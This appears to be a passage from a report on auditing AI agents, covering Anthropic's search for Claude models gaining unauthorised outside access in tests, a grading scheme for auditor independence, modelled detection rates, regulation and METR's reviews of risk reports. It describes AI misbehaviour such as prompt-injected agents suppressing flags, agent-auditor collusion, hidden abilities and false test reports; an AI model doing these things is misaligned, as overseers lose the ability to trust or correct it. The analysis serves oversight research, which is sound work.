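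Defenders answer that AI systems now produce far more material than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all.

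Claude's review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Even if the four were a random sample of such incidents, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of such incidents. But Anthropic had found three of them with an earlier AI search, so they were not a random sample and may have been easier to find than others.

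Defenders therefore want rules to state what people may trust AI auditors to do. One sensible limit is to treat flags and clean results differently. A person can check a flag by reading the flagged log, but checking a clean result means reading everything the auditor read. So a clean result is good evidence only if someone has measured how often the auditor misses the kind of fault it was looking for.

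In Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit protocol, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest what went wrong, but a named person with the authority to withhold approval must issue the opinion. This rule makes that person responsible for the result but does not give them time to check it. METR's researchers could check only a small part of what their AI analysts wrote about the Hugging Face incident.

### Grading an auditor's independence

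Professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is not enough for AI agents, and they grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the system share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The system itself |
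| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before signing them |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No trained component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

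Grade 2 evidence is digitally signed, and an outside witness keeps a fingerprint of the log so that later changes can be detected. Grade 3 also requires secure hardware that certifies which program produced each record. If a company won't disclose which model and tools it uses, its audit can score at most 1 on the second axis.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the same model as the audited system and relied on that system's account of its actions. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this weakest-link rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved favourable report needs only one axis to fail, because a corrupt auditor will sign anything, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any story.

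Records can have a high evidence grade and still be incomplete. A program might fetch only the first eight megabytes of a file, and a signature on that part would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes. The first scan in Anthropic's search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, and better protection against tampering would not have helped to find it.

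### Where the percentages come from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary agent that compares a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries and flags discrepancies. They consider four faults:

- An instruction hidden in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a discrepancy.
- Someone submits an invoice twice, with a different payee the second time.
- An operator changes the agent's log afterwards.
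- The agent and an AI auditor secretly agree to suppress a finding.

The chance that an audit finds and reports a fault the agent itself missed is the product of three numbers. The first is the chance that the auditing organisation reports a fault it knows about, set at 60% for an internal team, 90% for an outside firm and 100% for an auditor appointed by a regulator. The second is the chance that the AI auditor catches the fault, which falls as the auditor shares more components with the agent. The third is 1 if the evidence could reveal the fault and 0 otherwise.

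An internal audit that uses the agent's own model has a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the evidence could reveal. Multiplying this by 60% gives 5.9%. The table compares this audit with five others.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Altered log | Secret agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
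| Outside firm, agent's model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, different model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% |
| Internal team, no shared trained components, hardware-certified logs | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, no shared trained components, hardware-certified logs | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
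| Regulator's auditor, no shared trained components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from parameters they assumed rather than measured, and they stress that none of the results is evidence about a real agent. The percentages also leave out the human team's own testing, so 5.9% is only what a second AI agent would add. When they varied two of the assumptions, the figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

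Even that range may be too low. The 5.9% comes from assuming that 90% of the misses have a common cause, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.89 in the common-cause model. With a correlation of 0.4, close to what *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured within model families, the second agent would catch 54% of the faults that the first missed, and the internal audit would report 32% of the visible faults. But two copies of one model that share their tools may be more alike than two related models. In Song's tests of Claude, a second review caught only about 15% of the errors that the first had missed, judging from the published totals, though those reviews missed far more errors than the 10% assumed here.

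The high figures are no more certain. The 77.3% for the outside firm with no shared trained components depends on the assumption that models from several developers very rarely miss something for the same reason. If a panel of such models were no more diverse than the nine judges whose votes counted for about two independent votes, the figure would fall to 45.8%. The zeros are more secure because they depend only on the assumption that an altered log shows no trace of the change, in which case a better auditor would not help.

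### When the weakest link misleads

The weakest-link rule can grade a worse audit above a better one, according to the model's own figures. An internal team with no shared trained components gets an overall grade of 1, but it would report at least 51.6% of each type of fault. The outside firm that scores 2 on every axis gets an overall grade of 2, but it would report only 45.8% of three of the four types. A regulator that accepted only grade 2 would therefore reject the internal team's audit.

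The rule treats a 2 for control of the auditor as comparable to a 2 for shared components, but nobody has calibrated the scales against each other. Very different audits can also get the same grade. The auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 1 because it relies on the provider's logs, and it would miss every log that had been altered. The internal team with no shared trained components also gets a 1.

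Averaging the grades would be worse than taking the lowest. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared both methods with the model's result for each audit's worst type of fault, across all 64 combinations of grades. The average overstated the audit's quality in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. They recommend that auditors publish all three grades, and they describe their own minimum requirements for different levels of risk as provisional until someone has measured how well real audits perform.

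### What existing rules require

Most current rules on independence cover only who controls the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, requires organisations that certify companies' AI management systems to be impartial. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard does not address shared models or tampering with evidence. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence does not address these problems either.

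The European Union's AI Act allows providers of some high-risk systems to assess themselves and requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for others. For control of the auditor, Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-assessment a grade of 1 and outside assessment a 3. Their description of grade 2 seems to fit outside assessment better, because providers can usually choose and pay their notified body. The Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander read it, does not require logs that reveal tampering. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

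A British government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". A public body could follow this advice even if its testers used the audited system's model family and logs that operators can rewrite, but Ghanem and Al-Bander would give that audit a 0.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stricter rules about people and money. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends automating audits wherever feasible. That makes the other two axes more important, since an auditor with no financial ties may still use the audited company's model to do the audit.

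Some AI companies support such laws. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed two California bills on behalf of OpenAI. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Both bills had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision.

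### Safety cases and outside reviews

Companies have also begun to present their own evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

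A safety case gives an auditor specific claims to examine. But the developer usually writes it, so someone else has to check whether the evidence supports those claims. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, which make a similar argument.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Some of the report's evidence came from a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model, which had too small a sample and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

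Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developers intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

In October, three METR researchers gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

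The reason for the verdict affects how long it will last. If a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the assurance weakens as the model's abilities improve. Outsiders can test those abilities without relying on the developer's account, although a model could mislead them by hiding its abilities. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review would get at most a 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

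METR had much more access for its next assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers.

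People disagree about how far to trust METR as an outside evaluator. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

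METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties do not determine METR's conclusions. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access. Only a legal right of access would remove that weakness, and Ghanem and Al-Bander require enforceable access for a score of 3.

### What an audit statement should contain

An audit can support a definite claim without being a total certifier if its report states the limits of that claim. The table shows what a defensible statement would contain if a company audited an AI agent that writes software.

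| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent never reports a test as passed if the test failed or did not run |
| Inputs covered | All 200,000 customer sessions in October, except those over eight hours long |
| Error rate | The auditor caught 270 of 300 known violations and wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions |
| What the auditor and the agent share | The logging software, but not the developer or the model family |
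| Trusted base | The logging software, the labels on the known violations and the people who check the flags |
| Changes that void the statement | A new version of the agent, its tools or the auditor, or training on the auditor's verdicts |

Suppose the auditor flags 2,100 sessions and people confirm violations in 90 of them. Since the auditor catches about 90% of violations, the best estimate is 100 violations, ten of them undetected. The company can claim that the agent made a false report in about one session in 2,000, but not that this rate holds for the longest sessions.

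The property should be specific enough that two people reading the same session would usually agree on whether the agent violated it. "Causes no harm" is too vague. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a very independent audit of the wrong question gives only "well-attested irrelevance".

The statement should give dates and exclusions for the inputs it covers. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of AI agents inside four companies, gives its period as February 16 to March 16 and states whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions.

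The error rate has to include both misses and false alarms, because an auditor that flagged every session would catch every violation. The 300 known violations may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the company produced them by telling the agent to lie. If the auditor catches only 60% of real violations, 90 confirmed cases would mean about 150 violations in total, with about 60 undetected.

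A description of what the auditor and the agent share has to cover more than their model families. In the example, both depend on the same logging software, and faults in that software would affect even a simple program that checks the logs by fixed rules. The logging software therefore also belongs to the trusted base.

The last item is necessary because no general method can determine whether a property will still hold after a system's next change. Some statements do cover limited changes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. The reason for the verdict should determine the limits of that scope. If auditors judge a risk to be low because a model cannot yet carry out certain tasks, their statement should list those tasks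 and expire when a model completes them.
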